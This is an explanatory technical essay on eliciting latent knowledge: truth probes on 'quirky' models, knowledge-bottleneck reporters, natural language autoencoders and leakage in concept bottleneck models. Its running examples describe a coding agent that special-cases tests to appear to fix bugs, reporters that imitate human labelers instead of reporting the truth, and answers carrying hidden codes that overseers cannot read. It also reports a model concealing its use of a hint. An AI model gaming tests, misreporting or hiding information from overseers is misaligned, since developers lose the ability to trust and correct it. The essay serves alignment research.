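Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as someone describes a plausible scenario in which it fails, even if unlikely. They worry that a method that works for human-level AI systems may fail soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to find another. They also think the worst case may be easier to work on, because researchers can test ideas on paper in simple imaginary settings. In 2021, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a solution that works in the worst case was possible.

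Christiano and colleagues also describe more optimistic views. Some people expect that training on questions with known answers will lead to honest answers on harder questions, or that some other method will work in practice. Others think the problem will arise only with superintelligent systems, and that weaker systems, whose work people can check piece by piece, can help solve it first. Christiano and colleagues themselves find it plausible at first sight that honesty will carry over to harder questions, because the predictor already has to understand the scene, and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer.

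The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) discusses another optimistic argument, which it calls common among machine learning researchers. The argument is that if a system is honest early in training, keeping it honest takes only small updates, while making it dishonest would take a larger one. A developer could therefore train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, keeping each reporter close to the previous one. This could fail if a predictor develops a second, quite different way of predicting the world. The reporter would then need a new translation for that part, and adding a human simulator might be easier.

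Both sides may be right, because a failure can be possible but rare. Rare failures do little harm if the company uses the head only to sort ordinary changes written by people. But a search procedure that chooses actions by their predicted results, as in the vault, may find these failures because their predicted results look good.

### Three remedies and their counterexamples

The Alignment Research Center invited proposals in early 2022. It received 197 and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honorable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters for being useful to another AI system, or compressing the predictor's state. Others looked for a difference that a penalty could use to separate the truthful reporter from the one that predicts the labeler.

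One such difference is how much the answers depend on the world. For example, two scenes could have identical footage even though the diamond is safe in one and a hacked camera hides a theft in the other. The human simulator gives the same answer in both, while the direct translator gives different answers. A developer could reward reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state, but a human simulator could earn this reward by randomizing. It would estimate the probability a person would assign to each possible story, then use irrelevant details of the internal state to pick one. Its answers would still be right in training, where people are certain of what happened. If reviewers would assign an 80% probability to "fixed" for an unfamiliar kind of passing change, a head that randomized this way would output "fixed" for an arbitrary 80% of those changes.

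Another idea was to require continuity by penalizing reporters whose answers differ greatly between similar internal states. Suppose a robber raises a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the safe diamond, and raises it faster on each attempt. The camera catches the screen going up on the first nine attempts, but on the tenth it goes up between two frames. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost identical, so the direct translator's answers barely change, but the human simulator switches from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe".

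This assumes that similar internal states represent similar situations. But a predictor might store its picture of the world as something like a list of sentences, where inserting the word "not" changes the list slightly but greatly changes the world it describes. The direct translator would then have to be discontinuous. Similarly, changing one character can determine whether a program works.

The continuity penalty is even less useful for linear heads. The scores of two internal states h₁ and h₂ differ by at most ‖w‖ · ‖h₁ − h₂‖, where the bars denote vector length. Every linear head is therefore continuous, and penalizing jumps mostly keeps the weights small. In the example with two activations, keeping the weights small favors relying on the larger activation, whichever property it represents.

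Entrants also proposed penalizing reporters that depend on many of the predictor's activations, because the human simulator needs to know the observations, while the direct translator may need only a few intermediate results about the diamond. However, predicting what a person will believe can take less information than determining what is true. Suppose a skilled robber hacks the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the hack has succeeded, a person will believe the diamond is safe whatever happens next, so a reporter can give that answer without using any activations that represent the theft. Similarly, one activation may be enough to predict the reviewer's mark on a code change, while determining the state of the bug requires many. A developer who limits the head to a few activations to make it easier to understand could then push it towards the reviewer's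 answer.

Choosing a small set of activations in advance doesn't avoid the problem, because the predictor may store the same fact in different places in different scenes. Hiding activations at random may not help either, because if human simulation needs far fewer activations than direct translation, nearly every set large enough for translation will also be large enough for simulation.

These counterexamples are thought experiments, and most assume that simulating the labeler is simpler or faster than translating the predictor's state. They show that the penalties can't guarantee a direct translator, but a penalty might still make one more likely.

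Some researchers are still pursuing a related idea from the competition, that of training a model on increasingly careful evaluators and extrapolating to a perfect one. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes conditioning a language model on different levels of oversight during training, then eliciting its knowledge of an "ideal" evaluator when the model is in use. The Alignment Research Center had objected to the earlier proposals because a model could learn how the real evaluators behave without learning what a perfect one would say. Training contains no example of a perfect evaluator, so the model might extrapolate to one who is more careful than the others but could still be fooled.

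### Models that give known wrong answers

To study this problem, researchers need cases where they know both the truth and the misleading answer. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, created such cases by fine-tuning language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. In one task, the model had to say whether a sum was correct. When the prompt contained Bob's name, it learned to answer "true" only if the stated result was the correct sum with its first digit raised by one. They fine-tuned eight base models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 fine-tuned models.

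They then trained linear probes on the activations from Alice's prompts. Because the model normally answers these prompts correctly, a probe could learn to read either the truth or what the model was about to output. Testing the probes on Bob's prompts showed which they had learned. In the hardest test, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

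The measure was how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance a probe recovered:

(AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC (area under the ROC curve) between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the questions were also harder than those in training. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, and the floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers in his prompts. In the harder test, the best method's AUROC was 0.79 and the ceiling was 0.87, which implies a floor of about 0.55.

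Probes on middle layers usually followed the truth even when the model's output was wrong, but probes on later layers sometimes followed the output. Accuracy on Alice's prompts doesn't show this difference, so Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer whose score above chance was at least 95% of the best layer's.

This is good evidence that a simple probe can read the truth from a model that outputs something else. But the setting was favorable. The fine-tuning rewarded each model for giving correct answers under Alice's name, which encouraged it to compute them, and those prompts had nearly the same format as the Bob prompts later used to test the probes. The coding agent's training may not similarly encourage it to represent whether a bug is really gone. Some of Bob's mistakes also followed very simple rules. Recovery was lower when Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights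 instead of making a small adjustment to them, and when they varied the wording of the questions.

### From easy questions to hard ones

More recent studies have tested how far probes for truth generalize in models without this special fine-tuning. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) used Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, and MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. Probes trained on simple factual statements generally had a higher AUROC on MMLU than probes trained on 70% of the MMLU questions and tested on the rest. So labels from the harder task are not always better training data than clean labels from an easy one. The probes trained on simple statements could still be inaccurate on MMLU, and the study found that they generalized less well to exam questions than to logical variants of those statements.

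In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) varied difficulty more directly by increasing the number of steps needed to check a statement. Their factual tasks range from "The city of Paris is in France" to statements about how many of five or six listed cities are in a given country. Their arithmetic tasks use equations with one, two or three operations. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

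| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Equations with one operation | Simple facts about cities | 0.96 |
| Counts over two cities | Counts over five cities | 0.57 |
| Counts over five cities | Counts over five cities | 0.82 |
| Equations with two operations | Equations with three operations | below 0.65 |

The probe trained on two-city statements performed close to chance on five-city statements, even though a probe trained on five-city statements could recover much of the answer from the activations. Poulis and colleagues suggest that the model can check a two-city statement by comparing two facts, without counting. A probe trained on the easier task may therefore depend on a computation that doesn't help with the harder one. The arithmetic result is less clear because, with one style of prompt, even a probe trained on three-operation equations reached only 0.59 on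 them. The final activations may not contain the answer in a form that a linear probe can read.

High accuracy on the training task did not reliably show what a probe had learned. In early layers, probes trained on simple statements were nearly perfect on similar statements, but had an AUROC of about 0 on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. This problem went away in the middle layers.

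In the quirky-model experiments, harder questions were usually more difficult examples of the same task, such as sums with larger numbers, while Poulis and colleagues increased difficulty by adding steps. That difference, along with the special fine-tuning, may explain some of the difference in results. Poulis and colleagues also tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by 2026 standards. Their longer statements may have been harder for reasons other than the extra steps.

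Neither of these newer studies tested whether a probe would reproduce a labeler's errors on hard cases. A probe with an AUROC of 0.57 separates true from false only slightly better than chance, but it isn't necessarily a human simulator. To test whether it is, researchers would need hard questions for which they knew both the correct answer and the labeler's wrong answer.

The counting results are probably a better guide to the coding agent than the exam questions, many of which test recall. Deciding whether a change fixes a bug usually means following a program through several steps. A head trained only on short, easily checked changes might therefore fail on long ones even if the reviewers made no mistakes. To find out, the company would need reliable labels for some long changes, and those labels are the hardest for its reviewers to provide.

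## Making the model depend on its own answers

The company's reviewers can't reliably label long changes, but some consequences of a change are easy to observe. If the agent special-cased the tests, users will probably report the same bug again. The company can count those reports without understanding the code, so it could train the concept head through a task whose outcome depends on whether the bug is gone.

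The most popular idea in the 2022 competition on eliciting latent knowledge was to reward a reporter for being useful to a second AI system. The Alignment Research Center lists 16 prize-winning entries that do this. Most often, the second system had to guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers. Sometimes it predicted future footage or defended the cameras against tampering. An entry by Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar made the predictor itself rely on the answers.

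### Predicting from answers alone

In their design, the reporter watches the first half of a video and the predictor has to predict the second half. The predictor has no direct access to the first half or to the reporter's internal state, so it can only ask questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond in the room?", and work from the answers. This creates a knowledge bottleneck, because all information about the first half has to reach the predictor through answers that people can read.

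The whole system learns from how the videos actually continue. Within that loop, reinforcement learning teaches the predictor which questions to ask, using the same prediction error. The reporter also trains on questions that people have answered, which should keep its answers in ordinary language. The combined objective resembles the joint loss of a concept bottleneck model:

L = loss on the second half, given the answers + λ · loss on the questions people answered

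The first term is supposed to favor the direct translator, which answers from the information the model has. A human simulator's answers leave out any of that information beyond what a person would conclude, so a predictor that relies on them should do worse.

For the coding company, the task could be to predict whether users will report the bug again, given only the answer to "Is the bug fixed?" Take the same 1,000 past changes, 100 of which special-case the tests, and assume that users report every bug that remains. A truthful answer then settles the prediction every time. A head that copies the reviewers answers "fixed" for 700 changes, and the bug returns after one in seven of them. For each of those 700, the remaining uncertainty is

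−(1/7) · log₂(1/7) − (6/7) · log₂(6/7) ≈ 0.59 bits

where one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Over all 1,000 changes, this averages 0.41 bits. If the company uses the reviewers' labels only for the other 900 changes, both heads fit the labels equally well, and the 0.41 bits favor the truthful one.

The argument works only if the outcome depends on what people miss. If a camera hack is good enough, the footage looks the same whether or not the diamond is gone, so an honest answer about the diamond doesn't improve the prediction. Having a person make the predictions wouldn't help either. The Alignment Research Center points out that a human simulator has already predicted the rest of the video and worked out what a person would believe after seeing it. Its answers describe a world that works as people expect, so they may lead a person to the right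 footage more easily than the truth would.

The design also assumes that human vocabulary is adequate for predicting the next frame. The direct translator is supposed to pass on everything the model knows that can be put in human terms, but some of what determines the next frame may have no human name. In that case, even honest answers leave some error, and the system predicts less well than an ordinary network. The drop in accuracy may be small if a summary such as "the diamond is in the room" is enough. But training still rewards the system for reducing the remaining error by passing extra information through the answers.

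The crudest way to get around this dependence is for the predictor to ask what the first half of the video looked like and then do all the reasoning itself. The reporter could answer that question accurately and answer every other question by simulating a human. Penalizing long answers, or questions and answers unlike those a person would write, makes this harder.

### Answers as a code

The reporter's phrasing can also carry hidden information. If the reporter has 16 ways of saying that the diamond is safe, its choice among them can encode four bits about something else, since 2⁴ = 16. The predictor trains alongside the reporter, so it can learn what each version indicates, while people read all 16 as the same answer.

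Allowing only "yes" and "no" removes this channel, but the reporter can still give arbitrary answers to questions on which people are undecided. Suppose a scene raises 20 such questions. The labelers didn't know the answers, so the training data contain no labels for these questions and the label loss doesn't constrain the reporter's answers. Those answers can then carry 20 bits in an arbitrary code, one bit per answer.

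True answers usually carry less. If each question has one answer that is right nine times out of ten, and the questions are independent, the true answers carry

20 · (−0.9 · log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 · log₂ 0.1) ≈ 20 · 0.469 ≈ 9.4 bits

A code could therefore pack all 20 true answers into about half the space, on average, and use the other half for details that have no human name. The predictor would do better with this code than with plain honest answers, but a person who read "Is there a second robber? Yes" would not learn whether there was one.

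This advantage exists only if the predictor can use information that the true answers don't contain. Otherwise, a code can't improve on the true answers, though one that carries the same facts would do equally well. The Alignment Research Center considered channels of this kind essentially always available, and gave only honorable mentions to proposals that such channels could defeat.

### Limiting the code

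One remedy is an entropy penalty, which penalizes the reporter for each bit of information its answers carry. Limiting the answers to 9.4 bits in the example above removes the arbitrary code's extra capacity. But the limit restricts how much the answers vary, not what they mean, so a reporter could answer "yes" as often as an honest one while responding to different facts. The penalty also applies to honest answers. Always answering "no" carries zero bits and avoids the penalty, so training favors a truthful answer only if it improves the prediction by more than the penalty it adds.

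Small answer spaces limit how the model can phrase its answers, but it can still choose freely between "yes" and "no". Consistency constraints restrict that choice by ruling out answers that contradict each other. The 20 answers have 1,048,576 possible combinations. If only 1,000 of them describe a coherent situation, the capacity drops from 20 bits to about 10.

The reporter could still use those 10 bits by choosing which coherent situation to describe. It would have to find a believable world that fits the footage and also encodes the message, which may take too much computation. But the Alignment Research Center describes cases in which finding one would be easy. For instance, a reporter could say anything about the dark side of the moon without contradicting its answers about the vault.

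Developers can leave out questions about the moon, but they have to keep the ones they built the reporter to answer, such as "Has someone tampered with the camera?" When tampering is plausible, the footage doesn't show whether it happened, so the answer can be part of the code. The Center treated this as a substantial extra assumption and gave prizes to proposals that failed only in such cases.

A variant of the proposal has a similar weakness. In this variant, the predictor can offload some of its work to an AI system that reasons in human terms, so an honest description of the scene would save the predictor computing time. But a false description could save more. For example, the reporter might describe a room with a computer running whatever calculation the predictor needs, and the AI system would then work out the result.

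### When the shortest code repeats a mistake

Some entrants, including Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, proposed shrinking the reporter's input. In one version, another model compresses the predictor's state into a short code with enough information to answer many questions but not to reconstruct the footage. Without the details of the footage, the reporter should be less able to work out what a person would believe.

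However, the shortest code for human-readable answers may come from simulating the human. An ideal code uses few bits for likely situations and none for distinctions that never arise. If people's understanding of the world contains fewer distinctions than the world does, encoding their understanding takes fewer bits.

The company's reviewers think the questions "Did the tests pass?" and "Is the bug fixed?" always have the same answer. If they were right, an ideal code would need an average of 0.88 bits per change to record both answers for 700 passing and 300 failing changes. The true answers need 1.30 bits, because the 100 special-cased changes pass the tests without fixing the bug. Repeating the reviewers' mistake therefore saves 0.41 bits per change.

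The truthful answer reduced the prediction error by exactly that amount. If the developer minimizes prediction error plus β times the length of the code, both in bits, the truthful code has the lower total when β is below 1, and the reviewers' version has the lower total when β is above 1. So optimizing for accurate prediction and optimizing for short codes can push the same concept output in opposite directions.

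The Alignment Research Center wasn't sure a model could compute such a code in practice, because the most direct method would have to list every possible world. It expected a good compressor to translate directly in some places and imitate people in others.

### Predictive Concept Decoders

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar bottleneck to explain an existing language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A separate decoder, rather than Llama itself, depends on the concepts. The decoder is a copy of Llama with a small set of extra trainable weights, and it has to answer questions about Llama from the concepts alone.

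For each token (a word or part of a word), an encoder reads Llama's activations at one layer, a vector a of 4,096 numbers. It scores 32,768 directions in that space, which serve as the concepts, keeps the 16 highest scores and converts them back into a vector:

a′ = W_emb · TopK( W_enc · a + b )

TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The encoder never receives the question, so its concepts have to be useful for many different questions.

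Huang and colleagues first trained the encoder and decoder together on passages of web text, each split into three parts of 16 tokens. Llama read the first two parts, the encoder processed its activations from the second, and the decoder predicted the third. The training target was the passage's actual third part. This text only approximates Llama's behavior, but training on Llama's own predictions worked slightly worse. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumed about its users, such as their marital status.

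The decoder sometimes reported things that Llama did not. When a request for dangerous instructions was framed as part of a dream, the decoder recognized the harmful action about 50% of the time, while every other method, including asking Llama, stayed below 30%. In another test, Llama received the answer to a question about prime numbers as a secret hint. Llama tended to claim that it had used a clever trick, while the decoder was much more likely to mention the hint.

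Removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success rate on a more complicated trick. The bottleneck can also carry much more information than 20 yes-or-no answers. There are about 2¹⁹⁶ ways to choose 16 concepts out of 32,768, so the choice alone could carry up to 196 bits per token, and the decoder also receives the strength of each score.

The concepts got their names only after this joint training. An automated procedure collected passages on which a concept was highly active and described what they had in common. A second model used the description to predict how active the concept would be on other passages. The interpretability score is the correlation between these predictions and the actual activity. It rose with more training data but began to level off around 100 million tokens. Sparse autoencoders, which learn concepts by reconstructing activations instead of predicting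 text, overtook this method when they could use 50 concepts at a time. Up to a point, then, making the concepts more useful for prediction also made them easier to describe.

### Whether a useful name is a true one

Jacob Steinhardt, a coauthor of the paper, has argued for training systems of this kind on tasks whose outcomes people can check. The paper argues that an assistant that can predict a model's behavior from its activations must have learned something true about the model: "its competence implies understanding". Developers can improve such an assistant with more data and computing power, and the bottleneck lets people inspect what it relies on. Huang and colleagues add that if the decoder were a person, training would make the concepts readable to people by design. They call a language model a very rough proxy for that person.

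This is a good argument that the encoder and decoder together contain information about Llama. It is a weaker argument that the concept descriptions are accurate, because the decoder never receives them. Shuffling all 32,768 descriptions would not change the decoder's performance. In one example, Llama had been told that its user had male-pattern genetic predispositions, and the user asked about hormonal imbalances. The relevant concepts had descriptions such as "the token 'Jeff'" and "the name 'Luis'". Neither name was in the conversation, but both concepts helped the decoder infer that the user was male.

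Independent evidence sometimes supports a name. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and concepts related to dates were active in over 90% of such comparisons. Earlier work found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error. The evidence is weaker for Llama's refusals of harmful requests, which the decoder attributed to legal liability about half the time. A concept whose description includes legal contexts was active in 48 of 50 cases, but the same description also includes full stops and future events, so the concept may be active on a lot of harmless text.

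Accurate final answers are also weak evidence that the concept names are truthful. Schmalwasser and colleagues got accurate answers from random projections, and according to *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), random words can match the accuracy of concepts chosen by people when the concept layer is large enough. The effect is weaker when the task head may use only a few concepts, which is a point in favor of sparse designs.

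A more direct test is to give the decoder the words themselves. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to describe an activation in text and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. This resembles the 2022 idea of having a second system infer the predictor's activations. The researchers first trained the describer on summaries written by Claude, then penalized it for drifting too far from its initial behavior.

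They found little sign of hidden codes. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse. But in some early runs without the initial summaries, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. They thought enough optimization pressure would probably lead to hidden codes.

Readable descriptions can still be false. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), researchers trained two of these autoencoders on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. One started from Claude's ordinary guesses about what Qwen represented, and the other from guesses Claude had deliberately made false. Claude then judged how many of the resulting claims fit the text Qwen had read.

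| Initial descriptions | Activation variance explained, before and after reconstruction training | Claims that fit the text, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guesses | 0.61 → 0.70 | 21% → 7.6% |
| Deliberately false guesses | 0.33 → 0.68 | 0.08% → 0.7% |

The two systems ended up almost equally useful to their decoders, although one was about ten times as likely to make a claim that fit the text. A few true words may explain part of this, since even the false guesses usually included the last word of the text, which matters most for reconstruction. The rest of a description may be wrong in ways that still correlate with the text. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the general point in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can identify an activation while describing it wrongly. Picking one activation out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of information,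 which false sentences can supply.

It is less clear whether more pressure makes the claims worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so usefulness favors the truth to some extent. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same training on three open models. As reconstruction improved, the descriptions became more useful for answering questions about the text, but unsupported claims and writing defects also increased. A combined index of the two problems correlated with reconstruction quality at 0.78 to 0.96. Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, so this doesn't show that one causes the other. Lek and colleagues slowed the increase in these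 problems by rewarding descriptions for narrowing down the range of possible activations instead of predicting a single one.

Arbitrary codes do appear in experiments where researchers know all the facts. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, used small models and texts made by filling in the blanks of a template. In all five standard runs, the describer and its decoder developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false statements. In one case, the code used a blank the model had not yet read, so the description could not have been reporting its contents. This is much like giving an arbitrary answer to an undecided question.

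Dingeto exposed the codes by giving the descriptions to a separately trained decoder. The share of coded statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true statements still affected it. A developer could check a concept layer in the same way. The check would miss a false convention that both decoders learned from the same labels, such as using "fixed" for any change that passes the tests.

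When Dingeto trained the underlying model with extra heads that had to predict the true contents of the blanks, the codes disappeared, and new describers stated those contents correctly almost every time. But this fix requires the right answers during training, and the knowledge bottleneck was meant to remove that need.

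## How training on the task adds other information to concept activations

Concept bottleneck models can develop a simpler version of the hidden codes that a reporter might use. When the concept head and the task head train together, the concept head can reduce the task loss by encoding information in a concept's activation beyond what the concept's name describes. Its accuracy on the concept may not change.

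Suppose the coding company merges a change only if it fixes the bug and is small. Half of the past changes fix the bug, half are small, and the two properties are unrelated, so the company merged a quarter of them. This time the labels for "the bug is fixed" are all correct, but the model has no output for the size of a change. A task head that receives only a yes or no about the bug can reject the changes that don't fix it, but it can't distinguish small fixes from large ones. If it instead receives an activation that is 0.999 for small fixes and 0.99 for large ones, it can get every decision right.

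Both numbers round to "fixed", so the concept output is still perfectly accurate. But a person who reads 0.99 will think the model is slightly less sure about the bug, when the number reflects the size of the change. A program that merges only changes scoring above 0.995 would select the small repairs instead of the most certain ones.

### Task leakage and inter-concept leakage

Researchers define leakage with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

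I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B)

The entropy H(A) measures the uncertainty about A, and H(A | B) is the average uncertainty about A that remains for someone who knows B.

Write Cᵢ for the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ for its activation and Y for the task label. Task leakage, as Espinosa Zarlenga defines it, occurs when the activation contains more information about the final answer than the concept itself does:

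I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

In the coding example, the merge decision has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Knowing only whether the bug is fixed leaves the decision completely uncertain for half of the changes, so 0.50 bits of uncertainty remain and I(C; Y) is 0.31 bits. The leaky activation reveals every decision, so I(Ĉ; Y) is the full 0.81 bits.

Inter-concept leakage occurs when the activation contains more information about another concept than the true value of its own concept does:

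I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ), where j ≠ i

The comparison with the true value matters because many concepts are related. A bird with black wings is more likely to have a black tail, so an honest "black wings" output also contains some information about the tail. If the company's model had a second concept called "the change is small", the difference between 0.999 and 0.99 would be inter-concept leakage as well as task leakage. (The formula printed in Espinosa Zarlenga's paper has Cᵢ where Cⱼ belongs. This is presumably a slip, because I(Cᵢ; Cᵢ) is the entire entropy of the concept, and no activation can contain more information about a concept than that.)

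Leakage can also make corrections misleading. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti et al., 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatments from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumor's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. If training puts that information into the grade activation, a doctor who corrects the grade also changes the information about spread that the task head receives.

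### What a hidden signal costs

A rough calculation shows why minimizing the joint loss, where λ weights the concept loss, can favor leakage. For changes that fix the bug, an activation that is always 0.999 has a concept loss of −log 0.999, or 0.0010 nats. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) If the activation is instead 0.999 for half of these changes and 0.99 for the other half, the average loss is 0.0055 nats. Using the two values as a signal therefore adds about 0.0045 nats of concept loss.

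In return, it can save up to 0.693 nats of task loss, the cost of guessing between two equally likely answers. Leaking reduces the joint loss whenever

λ · 0.0045 < 0.693

which holds for any λ below about 150. If the concept head uses 0.9999 and 0.999 instead, the signal costs a tenth as much and the limit rises to about 1,500. In general, a signal made of 1 − ε and 1 − 10ε costs about 4.5ε, so no fixed weight rules out leakage if the activations can get close enough to 1. For comparison, Parisini and colleagues treat weights above about 10 as high.

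This is only an illustration, and it assumes that the concept head can distinguish small changes from large ones, that no other activation already provides this information, and that the task head can use the difference. The last assumption can fail. Suppose the task head multiplies the activation by a weight, adds a constant and must assign 99% probability to the correct answer in each case. The weight must be about 1,000 to separate activations of 0.99 and 0.999, and about 10,000 to separate 0.999 and 0.9999, but weight decay discourages weights that large.

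The difference is much easier to detect if the task head receives the raw scores before the sigmoid function turns them into probabilities. The raw scores for 0.99 and 0.999 are 4.6 and 6.9, so a weight of about 4 is enough. The same weight is enough for 0.999 and 0.9999, whose raw scores are also about 2.3 apart. Models that pass on raw scores can therefore reduce the concept loss from their signals without making the signals harder to detect.

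When activations are probabilities, a signal that is easier to read raises the concept loss more. If the activation were 0.999 for small repairs and 0.4 for large ones, a weight of about 15 would be enough to tell them apart, but the concept loss would rise by 0.46 nats. This trade lowers the joint loss only if the concept weight λ is below about 1.5. With λ that low, training can make the named output false for every large repair. A higher λ tends to confine the leakage to the activation's decimals.

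Parisini and colleagues observed a similar progression in a model trained to predict whether at least one of two concepts was present. When the concept head was trained independently, most activations of the first concept were close to 0 or 1. With joint training and λ = 1, the activations also varied with the other concept and the final answer, although rounding them gave essentially the same concept accuracy. With λ = 0.01, their distribution looked more like the final answer's than the concept's. The two concepts fully determined the answer, so leakage can arise even when no concept is missing.

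### The missing limit on what an activation contains

The first evidence of leakage came in 2021, from *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* by Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues. According to Espinosa Zarlenga, they showed that continuous activations can let the task head use information about other concepts or the task itself.

It is less clear whether rounding the outputs to 0 or 1 prevents this. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2021 work as showing that rounded outputs also leak, though less. Parisini and colleagues hold that a model has no leakage, by definition, if its concept head is trained independently and its outputs are rounded. Rounding removes the decimals, but mistakes can also carry information. If the company's head reported "fixed" only for small repairs, its yes-or-no output would reveal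 every merge decision. Independent training does not reward such mistakes, but some may still happen to correlate with the task.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, trace leakage to a gap in the training objective. The concept loss rewards an activation for containing information about its concept, but nothing penalizes it for containing other information. In the extreme case, one activation could encode the entire image and still achieve a perfect concept loss. The usual objective increases I(Ĉᵢ; Cᵢ) but places no limit on

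I(Ĉᵢ; X | Cᵢ)

which is the information that the activation contains about the input X beyond the concept. The layer is narrow in the sense that it has few activations, but each activation can hold much more than a yes or a no.

To test this, Almudévar and colleagues used datasets with many known properties and left some of them out of the concept list. In MPI3D, for instance, the task was to name an object's shape, and one of the missing properties was its position along the horizontal axis, which helped to predict the shape. After training, they used separate classifiers to predict each missing property N, first from the true concepts alone and then from the true concepts and the activations together. Their measure is the share of uncertainty about N that the activations remove:

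( H(N | C) − H(N | C, Ĉ) ) / H(N)

The table gives this share for the missing properties that were relevant to the task. The last column gives the accuracy of a variant that passes only yes-or-no concept values to the task head.

| Dataset | Share removed, ordinary network | Share removed, concept bottleneck model | Task accuracy, concept bottleneck model | Task accuracy, yes-or-no values only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
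| MPI3D | 35.0% | 28.1% | 99.9% | 24.2% |
| Shapes3D | 45.5% | 18.1% | 100% | 29.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 19.8% | 18.5% | 73.8% | 68.9% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 3.8% | 77.6% | 75.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.5% | 1.4% | 91.1% | 89.9% |

The results on MPI3D and Shapes3D are strong evidence of leakage. Both models predicted the concepts with 100% accuracy, so neither had an advantage from better concept predictions. The yes-or-no values supported a task accuracy of only 24% to 30%, but the ordinary concept bottleneck model was almost always right, so the rest of its accuracy must have come from the decimals in its concept activations.

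The effect was much smaller on the photographs of birds and animals. The listed concepts probably predicted the missing properties well enough that the activations could add little. Results on MPI3D and Shapes3D may therefore overstate leakage in models with good concept lists.

Almudévar and colleagues also left out properties unrelated to the task. On Shapes3D, the activations of the concept bottleneck model removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the picture's orientation, compared with 42.7% for the ordinary network. On MPI3D, the figures for vertical position were 7.4% and 11.3%. The task did not require this information, so some of what an activation contains is probably left over from the input. Extra information in an activation is therefore not enough to show that the task loss caused it to be there.

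### Accurate answers from random concepts

A task head can also get useful information from a concept layer that the task loss has never changed. Schmalwasser and colleagues showed this in 2026 by replacing the trained concept head with random weights and training only the task head. On CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of random concepts and approached that of a network with no concept layer. Trained concepts with meaningful names gave only slightly higher accuracy than the same number of random concepts.

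They explain this by showing how a task head could reconstruct the activations of the backbone, the frozen network that feeds the concept head. Take a backbone with only two activations, a₁ and a₂, and two concepts with arbitrary weights:

"striped" = 2a₁ + a₂
"red" = a₁ − a₂

Adding the "red" and "striped" outputs gives 3a₁, and subtracting twice "red" from "striped" gives 3a₂. The task head can therefore recover both backbone activations and classify the image as the original network would. This calculation works whether or not anything in the image is red or striped.

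The general version works in the same way. Suppose the backbone activations, a, vary along only m independent directions, so that a = Uz for some list z of m numbers. A layer of K random concepts outputs c = σ(Pa), where P contains the random weights and σ is an invertible function such as the sigmoid. If K is at least m, the task head can recover the activations exactly:

a = U (PU)† σ⁻¹(c)

The symbol † denotes the pseudoinverse, which here solves the equations for z. If the original network's last step is linear, the task head can then apply that step to a and reproduce the original answers.

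Real activations may lie near a curved surface instead of a flat one. For that case, Schmalwasser and colleagues use a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, under which enough random projections approximately preserve the distances between points. A sufficiently flexible task head could still recover the activations, and the number of concepts it would need depends mostly on how complex the surface is. The argument establishes only that such a task head exists, so a trained one may not work this way.

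Freezing the concept head stops the task loss from changing its outputs but doesn't control what the task head does with them. Researchers disagree about how much this reduces leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Ragkousis and Parbhoo, 2024) cites Mahinpei and colleagues for the view that joint training leaks more than sequential training, because the task can reshape the concept probabilities. Parisini and colleagues cite the same work as showing similar leakage under both methods.

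### Measuring leakage

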